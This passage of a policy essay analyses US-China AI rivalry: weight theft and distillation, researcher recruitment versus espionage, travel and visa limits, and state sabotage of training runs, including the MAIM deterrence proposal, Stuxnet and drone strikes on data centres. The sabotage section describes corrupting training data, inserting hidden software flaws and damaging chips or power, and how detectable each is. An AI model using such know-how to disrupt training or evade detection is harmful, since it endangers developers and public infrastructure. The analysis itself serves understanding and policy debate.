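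Such estimates are uncertain because nobody can rerun the Soviet programme without the spies. Alex Wellerstein, another historian, has stressed that the supply of uranium limited the programme's speed, and stolen drawings could not increase that supply. Soviet scientists also had to check what the spies sent, because their superiors feared that the Americans had planted false information.

Compute now plays roughly the role uranium played then. Ding's files resemble Fuchs's drawings in that the recipient would still have had to build the machine. Stolen weights would save more of the time, seven months out of nine in the example, because they are a finished product that the thief can copy for almost nothing, though the thief would still need to find chips to run them on.

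### Racing and secrecy

Easy theft should make racing less attractive, because a government gains little from paying for a lead that its rival can steal. Easy theft also gives the government a reason to hide what it builds. These effects can reinforce each other.

Suppose each month of lead is worth $1 billion to a government. It has a nine-month lead, but if it does nothing about theft, its rival will always be two months behind, so the lead is worth only $2 billion. A $5 billion crash programme would extend the lead to 15 months if nobody stole the results. Without better security, the rival would steal them, and the government's two-month lead would be worth $3 billion less than the programme cost. Spending $2 billion on security instead would protect the nine-month lead, which is worth $7 billion more than the security costs. With that security in place, the crash programme would be worthwhile,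 because a 15-month lead is worth $8 billion more than the combined cost of $7 billion.

Easy theft discourages a government from racing only while it can't prevent the theft, so a government that gets its laboratories to level 5 has removed one of the best reasons not to race. Easy theft also gives the country that is behind a reason to spend less on training new models and more on chips to run copied ones. From outside, this spending would look like an arms race, and Horinger could be used either to train new models or to run copied ones.

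The example leaves out another drawback of security. Rosen thinks that isolating systems and restricting employees' access could slow model development. If these measures slowed a developer by a fifth, a nine-month lead would shrink by about two and a half months over a year. That is less than the seven months lost to a single successful theft, but the developer would lose that time every year, whether or not anyone tried to steal from it.

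So far American companies have only partly restricted access to their models. Anthropic now gives customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning and can ask those who seem suspicious to prove who they are. It has also kept Mythos from the public, though mainly because people could misuse it. But companies earn money by selling access to their models, and Lambert doubted in February that any leading laboratory would soon stop. As long as they keep selling access, commercial pressure will limit secrecy more than either the arms race or the intelligence contest model predicts.

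### Evidence that could settle it

The agencies could easily improve their case on distillation by publishing the dates on which each company's accounts queried each American model. Developers could also train two copies of the same model with the same compute, one with a rival's answers and one without, then put both through full reinforcement learning and compare them on tests that were in neither copy's training data. A large difference early in training that had mostly disappeared by the end would support Beren and Lambert. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but the details would matter a great deal.

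A real interruption of distillation would be even more informative. If American developers shut out most transfer stations for a year and the average Chinese lag grew from seven months to a year or more, it would be fair to call distillation the core of the Chinese strategy. The lag should grow most at the companies that had relied on distillation. If the lag stayed about the same while Chinese companies bought more chips and hired more experts, copying was mainly a way to save money.

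Evidence that model weights had been stolen would probably emerge only through a mistake by the thief. An indictment might trace the files out of a laboratory, or a foreign model might turn out to contain long runs of numbers identical to those in an American one. A thief who kept the weights secret and used them only for spying might leave neither kind of evidence, in which case outsiders would be least likely to learn about the theft that best fits the intelligence-contest model.

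## Whether the competition for researchers is hiring or espionage

A government that steals a finished model still needs people who can build the next one. Researchers can choose where to work, so a rival can often hire them legally by offering more money. This makes it hard to tell when a state is competing for researchers and when it is running an intelligence operation.

### Skill that nobody has written down

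Much of what an experienced researcher knows is tacit, learned through practice and impossible to write down in full. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. The design was public, but the only laboratories that got the laser working had been in contact with people who had already built one.

People who train frontier models presumably have similar skills, such as judging which small experiments' results will hold at a much larger scale, or noticing early that a long training run is going wrong. A model's weights contain the results of those judgements but not the reasons for them. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a Singapore academic on what would happen if visa rules and security reviews kept ordinary engineers from moving between the two countries: "What stops moving is the tacit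 layer." This skill may become less valuable as AI systems design more of the experiments, because more of it will then be in the weights.

In Operation Paperclip, American intelligence officers recruited German scientists for an arms race. In 1945 the American army shipped home parts for about 100 German V-2 rockets and tons of technical documents, but it still wanted the engineers. The operation brought more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to the United States, partly to keep them away from the Soviet Union. They included Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's development and later directed work on the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. An intelligence body under the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran the operation and altered some recruits' files to hide their Nazi pasts.

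The Soviet Union mostly took German engineers by force, though Fowler, Dicker and Zhang, in *Is China winning the AI talent race?*, write of both Americans and Soviets "enticing" them. In October 1946 Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,000 specialists and put them on trains east with their families. The Americans treated their Germans as permanent staff, while the Soviets treated theirs more like sources to question. Soviet managers kept the rocket engineers apart from the main Soviet projects, learned what they could from them and sent them home in the 1950s.

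### Employees, returnees and agents

Most movement of AI researchers is ordinary hiring, which supports neither model. When Meta set up a superintelligence laboratory in 2025, all 11 recruits it named were immigrants, seven of them from China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Meta's main competitors for these researchers were other American companies.

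Governments also pay to attract scientists. China's Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered researchers abroad good salaries, laboratory funding and help with housing. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor, Qiming, typically paid signing bonuses of three to five million yuan, or roughly $420,000 to $700,000. Building up a scientific workforce because a rival is ahead fits the arms-race model. The intelligence-contest model fits better if recruits keep their foreign jobs and hide the arrangement. A US Senate investigation in 2019 found non-disclosure terms in some Thousand Talents contracts. A programme can also reward theft without ordering it. Linwei Ding may have hoped for such a reward when he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai while still employed by Google.

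A spy service that recruits an agent usually wants that person to stay in their current job. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for an engineer at the American company GE Aviation to give a talk at a Chinese university for $3,500. He later asked for increasingly specific information about the company's engine fan blades. By then the engineer was working with the FBI, and Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to meet the engineer. An American judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Xu's approach relied on the trust between academics who invite each other to speak, and Jon Lindsay considers this kind of abuse of cooperation central to intelligence work.

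Nothing in the public record on AI laboratories is as well documented. *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had found a spy at its office, but a post on a partisan blog cannot establish that. The evidence that the companies are worried is stronger. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes them recruiting former intelligence staff, including from the CIA. It also quotes the head of Strider, who thinks foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider benefits from that belief because it sells intelligence to companies.

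### Where the researchers went

Two studies seem to disagree about whether the United States is losing its Chinese AI researchers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 people from a sample of 675 researchers whose papers were randomly chosen from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. The 100 were everyone in the sample who had a first degree from a Chinese university and was studying or working at an American institution. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

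In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Nearly 70 percent of those who had ever had an American affiliation now worked in China. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 researchers named on seven papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions.

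Both findings can be true. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States, 100 go home and DeepSeek hires 20 of them. A study of the original 1,000 would find that 90 percent had stayed, while a study of DeepSeek's staff would find 20 people with American experience, all of whom had left. The Hoover study is therefore good evidence of who built DeepSeek's models, but not of how many researchers the United States loses.

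Neither study is very precise. The share of DeepSeek authors who had worked only in China could be anywhere from 41 to 65 percent, depending on the 85 whose careers are unknown. With a sample of only 100, the true share of researchers who moved to China could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. Researchers who published conference papers in 2019 are also not the same group as the people who train frontier models now.

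An average can obscure the moves that matter most. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. No public evidence suggests that a government sent him to the United States or recruited him there.

The larger change is that fewer Chinese researchers seem to be coming to the United States. American institutions' share of NeurIPS authors fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while the Chinese share rose from 11 to 28 percent. The United States still depends heavily on earlier arrivals. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites an estimate that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. But if China can train enough researchers, it has less need to recruit Americans for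 their labour. Any continued effort to recruit people inside American laboratories would then more likely be aimed at obtaining the laboratories' secrets.

### China's limits on leaving

Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing has long held the passports of senior officials and state executives, but it had previously only required some private-sector AI engineers to report their trips. Officials chose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country as well as their rank and employer. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reported that in April the government had also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and had barred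 Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

The limits grew in September. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese account of further Bloomberg reporting, reports that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval for even short trips. The requirement is not a blanket ban, and nobody outside the government knows how many families it covers. Both reports rely on anonymous sources.

A published regulation that took effect on 15 September lets officials stop citizens from leaving China if they break rules on technology exports in ways that could endanger industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The regulation sets no maximum length for these bans, although bans for crimes committed abroad last from six months to three years. Officials need not tell people about a ban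 if doing so could affect national security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator says ordinary travellers are not the target. Because the regulation applies to people who have broken a rule, it does not by itself explain why law-abiding engineers at DeepSeek need approval.

These limits fit both models. A government in an arms race might hold on to scarce experts for the same reason it holds on to scarce chips. A government in an intelligence contest would worry that a foreign service might approach its experts at conferences abroad. The family rule suggests at least some fear of defection, since a traveller whose children are at home is more likely to return.

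The limits could also backfire. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, has said that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, presumably before officials think them important enough to restrict.

### American visas and vetting

The United States mostly limits who may enter and work. In 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and visiting researchers with ties to certain institutions linked to the Chinese military. Congress later required Chinese citizens to get a waiver to work at three nuclear weapons laboratories, according to the American Institute of Physics. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

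New limits in 2026 applied to foreigners in general. Caixin's *U.S. Slashes Visa Time Limits for Foreign Students, Chinese Journalists* (2026) describes a rule ending open-ended stays for foreign students and exchange scholars, also from 15 September. Physics Today reports a rule that stops foreign graduate students from changing programmes. The administration also wanted a $100,000 fee on some H-1B visa petitions for skilled workers. After a judge blocked it, officials proposed a new fee of $103,265, according to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (2026).

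These measures look more like immigration policy than either an arms race or an intelligence contest. A government racing for talent would be unlikely to charge employers six figures to bring in an engineer, and one worried about spies would pay more attention to what the engineer could access at work. Anthropic has warned investors that the government might use visas to punish the company for its views on AI policy, which would be another motive.

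Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue for vetting foreigners based on risk instead of excluding them. Arithmetic supports them. Suppose five of a company's 1,000 foreign researchers are passing secrets to a government. If investigators flag four of the five, but also 5 percent of the innocent researchers, about 50 of their 54 suspects will have done nothing wrong. If they closely check only the 50 people who can copy the model weights, they will wrongly flag two or three. They might miss a spy elsewhere in the company, but that spy would have less to steal.

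### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the best evidence of the harm broad suspicion can do. The department aimed to catch spies and trade-secret thieves, but prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao (2021), in *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, identified 77 cases. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter. The conviction rate makes the programme look somewhat worse than it was, because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, where US police could not arrest them.

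The cases against academics went badly for prosecutors. They dropped their charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, after a year, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. A jury did convict the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of offences that included lying about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan, but in 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, so China still gained a leading scientist.

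Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire*. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Those who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and many who had thought about leaving may stay.

Defenders of the initiative reply that the threat was real and that a failed prosecution does not prove a scientist harmless. In early 2022 the FBI's director said the bureau was opening a new China-related counter-intelligence case about every 12 hours. Xu Yanjun was also convicted under the initiative. The Justice Department's own review found no racial bias in its decisions to prosecute, though the department ended the programme partly because so many people believed there was bias. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a hawkish Washington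 institute, adds that Chinese law obliges citizens to cooperate with their country's intelligence officials, so even a loyal employee could be pressured. In 2024 the House of Representatives voted to revive the programme under another name, but the bill did not become law.

The initiative's defenders have a good case for investigating spies, but a weaker one for treating undisclosed grants as a sign of spying. Critics can overstate the harm to AI research. If the initiative had driven out large numbers of established AI researchers, Sheehan and Zhuang should have found far more than ten in China. The initiative may have done more to discourage students from coming, but the pandemic and better opportunities in China also kept students at home, and no available figures separate these causes.

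The worst American loss of this kind came in 1955, when the United States deported Qian Xuesen to China after negotiations with Beijing over American prisoners. Qian had arrived from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and gone to Germany in 1945 to question von Braun for the American military. In 1950 the FBI accused him of having been a Communist, and he lost his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge of American secrets would go out of date.

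Qian went on to lead China's missile programme. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did." The Soviet Union also helped the programme until 1960, supplying missiles to copy and engineers. But Qian knew how to organise a large research programme and train young engineers, and those skills lost little of their usefulness during his five years of waiting.

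### How to tell an asset from a worker

Skills like Qian's stay useful for decades, while secrets about a laboratory's current project may be worth little after a year. If China's travel limits apply to people who have recently worked on unreleased models, and lapse about a year after they move to other work, Beijing is protecting secrets. If the limits also cover talented people with no access to secrets, and never lapse, it is keeping labour at home. It would also help to know whether the Ministry of State Security or an economic ministry approves the trips.

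Job offers could be just as useful for telling hiring from espionage. An ordinary employer will pay for general ability and want new staff to start soon, while a spy service will prefer people with access to a particular system and may pay them to stay in their current jobs. Such evidence is most likely to appear in court records. One indictment of an intelligence officer for paying a current employee of a frontier laboratory would be strong evidence that this happens. Several such indictments within a few years, involving different laboratories, would suggest a policy.

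The same reasoning applies to Washington. American officials would offer DeepSeek's engineers visas if they wanted them as workers, but would encourage them to stay in their jobs in Hangzhou and report in secret if they wanted them as intelligence assets. The CIA published videos in Mandarin in 2025 inviting Chinese officials to make contact, so it is interested in sources who stay in place, though no public evidence shows that it has approached AI engineers. A short trip abroad would be enough for a first meeting, which may be why Beijing wants to approve short trips as well as long ones.

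## Whether states would sabotage each other's training runs

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes attack as a "lesser included case" of espionage, meaning that a spy with enough access to steal a laboratory's files can usually damage them too. But the two aims conflict, because a government that is copying its rival's models wants the next training run to succeed, and sabotage may lead the victim to find the intruder and cut off access. Sabotage makes most sense for a state that cannot steal what it needs, or that fears what its rival will do before it can catch up.

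### What sabotage could aim at

Training runs are often interrupted even when nobody sabotages them. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that 54 days of training its largest model, on about 16,000 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours. Most came from faulty hardware. Meta still kept the chips doing useful work more than 90 percent of the time, because developers regularly save a copy of the partly trained weights and can restart from the last one. On those figures, an interruption stopped useful work for less than 20 minutes on average.

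A saboteur who caused 20 more crashes would therefore have delayed Meta by less than seven hours, which is hardly worth the trouble. Meta might never have suspected anything, since the number of ordinary faults would vary by about 20 either way by chance, so this kind of sabotage is easy to deny.

A hidden error could delay a training run far more. If someone introduces a flaw on day 30 of a 90-day run and engineers find it on day 31, they go back to the previous day's copy and lose a day. If they find it on day 80, they lose 50 days. The flaw could be corrupted training data or a small change to the training software. The saboteur cannot be sure of the result, though, because developers test a model while it trains, and a flaw subtle enough to escape those tests may also do little harm.

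Physical damage is much easier to see, but its cause may still be unclear. FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) describes a fault at an Amazon data centre in Virginia that disrupted banking, logistics and government operations in October 2025, with no attacker involved. Investigators might need weeks to rule out an accident after a power failure or a fire, though not after a missile strike.

The table gives rough judgements for six kinds of target. There are too few public cases to measure the delays.

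| Target | When the victim would notice | How easily the saboteur could deny it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Perhaps months later, or never | Very easily, since flawed data is common | None to several months |
| Software | At once for a crash, much later for a subtle error | Easily | Minutes to months |
| Chips | At once if they stop working, later if they give wrong results | Easily for scattered faults, less so for mass failure | Days to months, longer for a country that cannot buy replacements |
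| Power | At once | Fairly easily at first | Hours, or more than a year if heavy equipment needs replacing |
| Buildings | At once | Hardly at all after a military strike | Months to years, less if the victim has spare capacity |
| Staff | At once for a death, perhaps never for a disloyal employee | Depends on the method | Hard to measure, and longest where one person's skill is rare |

Quiet sabotage can cause long delays because the victim does not know about it, but that secrecy also makes it hard to use as a threat.

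### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a threat of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They consider a state that rushes to build a superintelligence, which Delaney defines in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain. Losing control of the system would endanger everyone, while keeping control would let the state threaten its rivals' survival. A rival government has reason to stop the project either way, so it need not work out which outcome is more likely.

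Hendrycks and his co-authors then describe a ladder of ways to stop it. A state first spies on the rival to find out what it is building and where. It can then use insiders or hackers to covertly sabotage a training run. If that is not enough, it can launch cyberattacks that the victim will certainly notice, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is military strikes on data centres, which the three authors think will probably be unnecessary, and the last is threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

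Because every major power can climb this ladder, they argue, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance, and each should see that it is better not to try. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to get better at disabling AI projects, to tell each other how they would respond to a dangerous one, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

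They also claim that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. But in one version of the summary, the world is only "approaching" such a situation, and states "may threaten to sabotage" dangerous projects. In the version posted online as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, states "may preventively sabotage" them. This difference is important because a threat succeeds if nobody has to carry it out, whereas states resort to preventive sabotage when a threat has failed or nobody has made one.

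MAIM combines the two models. It addresses a danger from the arms-race model, that one state is about to take a lead the others can never close. The lower rungs of its escalation ladder are ordinary activities in an intelligence contest, but its purpose is deterrence, which Rovner considered mostly irrelevant to such contests. If MAIM worked, it would show that he had underestimated how much spies and saboteurs could strengthen a government's threats.

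MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction threatens a country with ruin, while a state that defies MAIM may lose only its project, or some of the time spent on it. Suppose a successful bid is worth $200 billion to a government, and sabotage would waste $5 billion of work. If rivals had a 90 percent chance of stopping the bid, it would still be worth making, because the expected gain would be $20 billion and the expected loss $4.5 billion. Rivals would need about a 98 percent chance of stopping the bid to deter the government.

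A government could fear the war that might follow sabotage more than the sabotage itself, and the saboteur would have to fear that war too.

### Whether the threat would work

The scheme depends on governments believing that a superintelligent rival could overwhelm them. An essay in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives reasons to doubt that it could. Cyberattacks have never disabled an entire society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all its capabilities, and a more intelligent attacker would still have no reliable way into a system that is physically cut off from outside networks. But governments' decisions depend more on what they believe about this threat than on whether they are right. In a RAND exercise about an AI race, described in *Infinite Potential*, players' willingness to consider steps that might destabilise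 relations with China depended on how much of an advantage they thought the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would have.

A government that believes in the danger has to detect it in advance. Jason Ross Arnold argues in an AI Frontiers article on MAIM's observability problem that this may be too hard. Spies can count chips and watch construction sites, but a better training method may not require more chips or new buildings. Progress could be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and several laboratories may be working at once. The spying needed to keep up could also provoke a crisis. Estimates of China's lag range from three to ten months, even though they are based on models that anyone can test.

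Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states do not need a perfect view of each other's projects, because a serious bid for superintelligence would take enormous data centres and a large staff, and laboratories are not well protected against spies. The reported security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic support the last point, at least for a foreign service watching the United States. It is less clear that American agencies can learn as much about Chinese laboratories. Under MAIM, a laboratory that protected itself against the best spies would keep its weights safe, but its rivals could no longer tell whether they had reason to attack it.

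Another difficulty is where to draw the red line. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Progress toward that point is gradual, so a laboratory whose systems do 80 percent of its research looks much like one whose systems do 90 percent. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that this line may also be too late, since nobody knows how much time would remain once a state had crossed it. He wanted earlier lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that deterrence has often worked with blurred lines. That is true, but blurred lines work best when the state enforcing them has time to wait for more evidence. A government that expects to have only weeks will be tempted to act on a suspicion.

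Critics also point out that a state can spread its computing over many sites. Google trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre in 2023. Suppose a developer divides a 90-day run equally among five sites and a rival destroys one at the start. If the other four carry on at full efficiency, the run takes about 112 days, a delay of about three weeks. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider a related defence, burying data centres deep underground, and argue that it would be slow and extremely expensive and would not stop insiders or hackers. The same argument applies fairly well to dispersal, which protects a project from bombs more than from spies, because all five sites would run the same software and one hidden error could spoil the work of all of them.

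The hardest objection to answer is that a secret weapon makes a poor threat. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay explained the problem in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). To make a rival believe it can break into a network, a government has to reveal something about how it would do so, and the rival can then fix the weakness. Missiles still work after a government displays them, but a threat to fire them at a nuclear power over a training run is much harder to believe.

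A covert attack may also fail to deter the victim, who may not know who was responsible or even that there was an attack. In another of the exercises in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players faced a global cyberattack and wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. An engineer whose training run keeps failing has even more possible causes to consider, starting with faulty hardware. The saboteur could warn the victim privately, so Poznansky's distinction between hiding from the public and hiding from the victim helps MAIM. But a warning would prompt the victim to look for the intruder, which would probably shorten the delay caused by the sabotage.

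These objections are weaker against the simpler claim that states might sabotage a rival to gain time. Such sabotage requires only fear and an opportunity, not a clear red line or a convincing threat. The simpler claim is also less reassuring, because it gives no reason to think the rival will hold back.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, suggest that the United States rely on resilience instead. They do not try to slow AI progress, but want the country to be able to withstand a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities, whoever reaches AGI first. A country that expects to survive coming second has little need to sabotage the leader, but it would have to prepare for attacks by systems that nobody has yet seen.

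### The CNAS study and military strikes

Bombing data centers, the most extreme form of sabotage, made headlines in September 2026. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) presented its title as the advice of Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy institute. The article reported on CNAS's study *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published on 27 August.

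Stokes's executive summary recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is the closest any of its nine recommendations comes to calling for bombing. He also recommends talks with China about AI and better tracking of the inputs to advanced systems and their performance. If China develops AGI first, he wants the United States to be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology.

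In passages quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes writes that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leading state's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He adds that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". But a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

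A week after publication, Stokes said at an online event that agencies including the Pentagon and the NSA should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. Wilkins's headline that it was time to "consider" strikes is therefore roughly accurate, while TechRadar's presented an option as a recommendation. Stokes starts from a hypothetical in which artificial general intelligence exists or is imminent, but doesn't judge whether that will happen, so Wilkins is wrong to say that Stokes assumes it is inevitable.

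The study gives MAIM only limited support. It is evidence that people who advise the American government take the upper rungs seriously enough to plan for them. But Stokes is considering how to stop China, and a mutual arrangement would also require the United States to accept that China could stop an American project. He doubts that artificial general intelligence would automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. He also warns that its arrival might be neither sudden nor observable, in which case even a government that had planned to intervene might not know when to do so.

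### What Stuxnet achieved

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Journalists and former officials have attributed the attack to the United States and Israel, but neither country has formally acknowledged it. Stuxnet changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings.

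David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Kim Zetter writes in *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) that about 8,700 were installed at the time, and that Iran would normally have replaced some 800 in a year because of defects. The loss would therefore have been around 11 percent of the total. The damage was hard to distinguish from bad engineering, which helped keep the operation secret but also makes its effect hard to measure.

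Estimates of the delay differ much more. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013, finding that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the attacks. The officials were describing their own government's operation, so they had better information than Barzashka but also more reason to think well of it. Both could be partly right, since Iran might have expanded even faster if its centrifuges had not kept breaking.

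Stuxnet did not make Iran stop enriching uranium. It could hardly have deterred Iran, which did not know it was under attack for most of the operation. After a security company in Belarus found the malware in June 2010, Iran cleaned its systems and installed more centrifuges. Stuxnet is a good precedent for sabotage that delays a rival, but a poor one for MAIM, which relies on deterrence.

American operations against North Korea's missiles are similar. Sanger and William Broad reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the missile programme in 2014. Many missiles then failed, but outside experts could not tell how many failures were due to sabotage and how many to poor manufacturing. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile a few months after the report.

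A training run would be both a better and a worse target than Natanz. If a developer lost 11 percent of its chips at the start of a 90-day run and could not replace them, the run would take about 11 days longer. An 18-month delay would matter far more in AI than it did in uranium enrichment, because it would cover several generations of models, but nothing about Stuxnet suggests that a saboteur could cause one. The saboteurs at Natanz also needed years to prepare for one type of machine, which Iran kept using. AI developers change their chips and software much more often, so access that took two years to gain might be useless by the time it was needed.

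### What has happened so far

As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's training run. As with the theft of weights, this is only weak evidence that none has done so. A victim may have mistaken sabotage for a fault, and a company that did discover sabotage might not want to tell its investors.

One known case of a sabotaged training project involved no state. In 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern it accused of maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It later sued the intern for eight million yuan, about $1.1 million. ByteDance denied rumours that the interference had affected 8,000 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. The episode suggests that even a junior insider can do some harm, though it does not show that the harm would be large enough to interest a government.

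States have attacked data centres, but openly and during wars. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes the strikes as part of a wider Iranian campaign that also hit military bases and energy facilities, in retaliation for the American and Israeli attack that began in February. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian state media justified the Bahrain strike by saying the site supported American military and intelligence operations.

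The drones damaged the buildings and cut off power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. In September Amazon concluded that it could not recover resources and data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* for the Council on Foreign Relations.

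In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities. Days later Ukraine hit another data centre, which Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, was still building.

The Yandex strikes came closer to an attack on AI, because the sites held the company's three supercomputers. Martin expects almost no effect on the global competition, since Russia is years behind, but thinks the strikes will set Russian AI back further. The machines use American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. A similar loss would hurt China more than the United States, because China is short of advanced chips and American companies can buy more. MAIM might therefore be less mutual than its name implies.

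Neither attack is strong evidence of whether a state would sabotage a training run in peacetime. Iran and Ukraine were already exchanging fire with their enemies, so hitting one more kind of building added little to the risk of war. Nothing suggests that either was trying to stop an AI model from being finished. The attacks did show how exposed data centres are, and Martin points out that they are large, immobile and hard to hide. Two of the Yandex sites did both AI work and everyday cloud computing, so a strike meant for a training run at such a site could stop people from paying for food. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions at data centres can also put vital government functions at risk, so the victim might see an attack as serious even if the attacker meant it to be limited.

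Iran has since made something close to a deterrent threat. Its security chief warned in October that data centres in the Gulf and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if fighting resumed. Iran had earlier threatened the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, and the Emirates are reportedly reviewing the original plan for it to cover ten square miles. If the threat contributed to the review, it worked because Iran made it openly, with weapons it had just used, rather than through secret sabotage. Iran was also objecting to a war, not to progress in AI.

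There is less evidence that MAIM already describes relations between the United States and China. Washington's stated aim of keeping a lasting lead in AI is close to the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter. Yet China has not publicly threatened to sabotage American training runs, and the prospect of sabotage has not visibly made Washington more cautious. Chinese leaders may not believe that superintelligence is near, or they may have given a warning in private. Either way, sabotage could be easy and the buildings vulnerable without a system of deterrence existing.

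### What would settle the question

Proof of sabotage would most likely come from a prosecution, a defector or a developer that published its technical evidence. One well-supported case would show that states are willing to do it. Showing that they do it regularly would be harder, because each developer sees only its own failures. The early-warning system that Emil Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force could help if laboratories reported unexplained training failures as well as break-ins. If the same rare fault appeared at three competing laboratories in one month, that would be much more suspicious than three faults at one laboratory.

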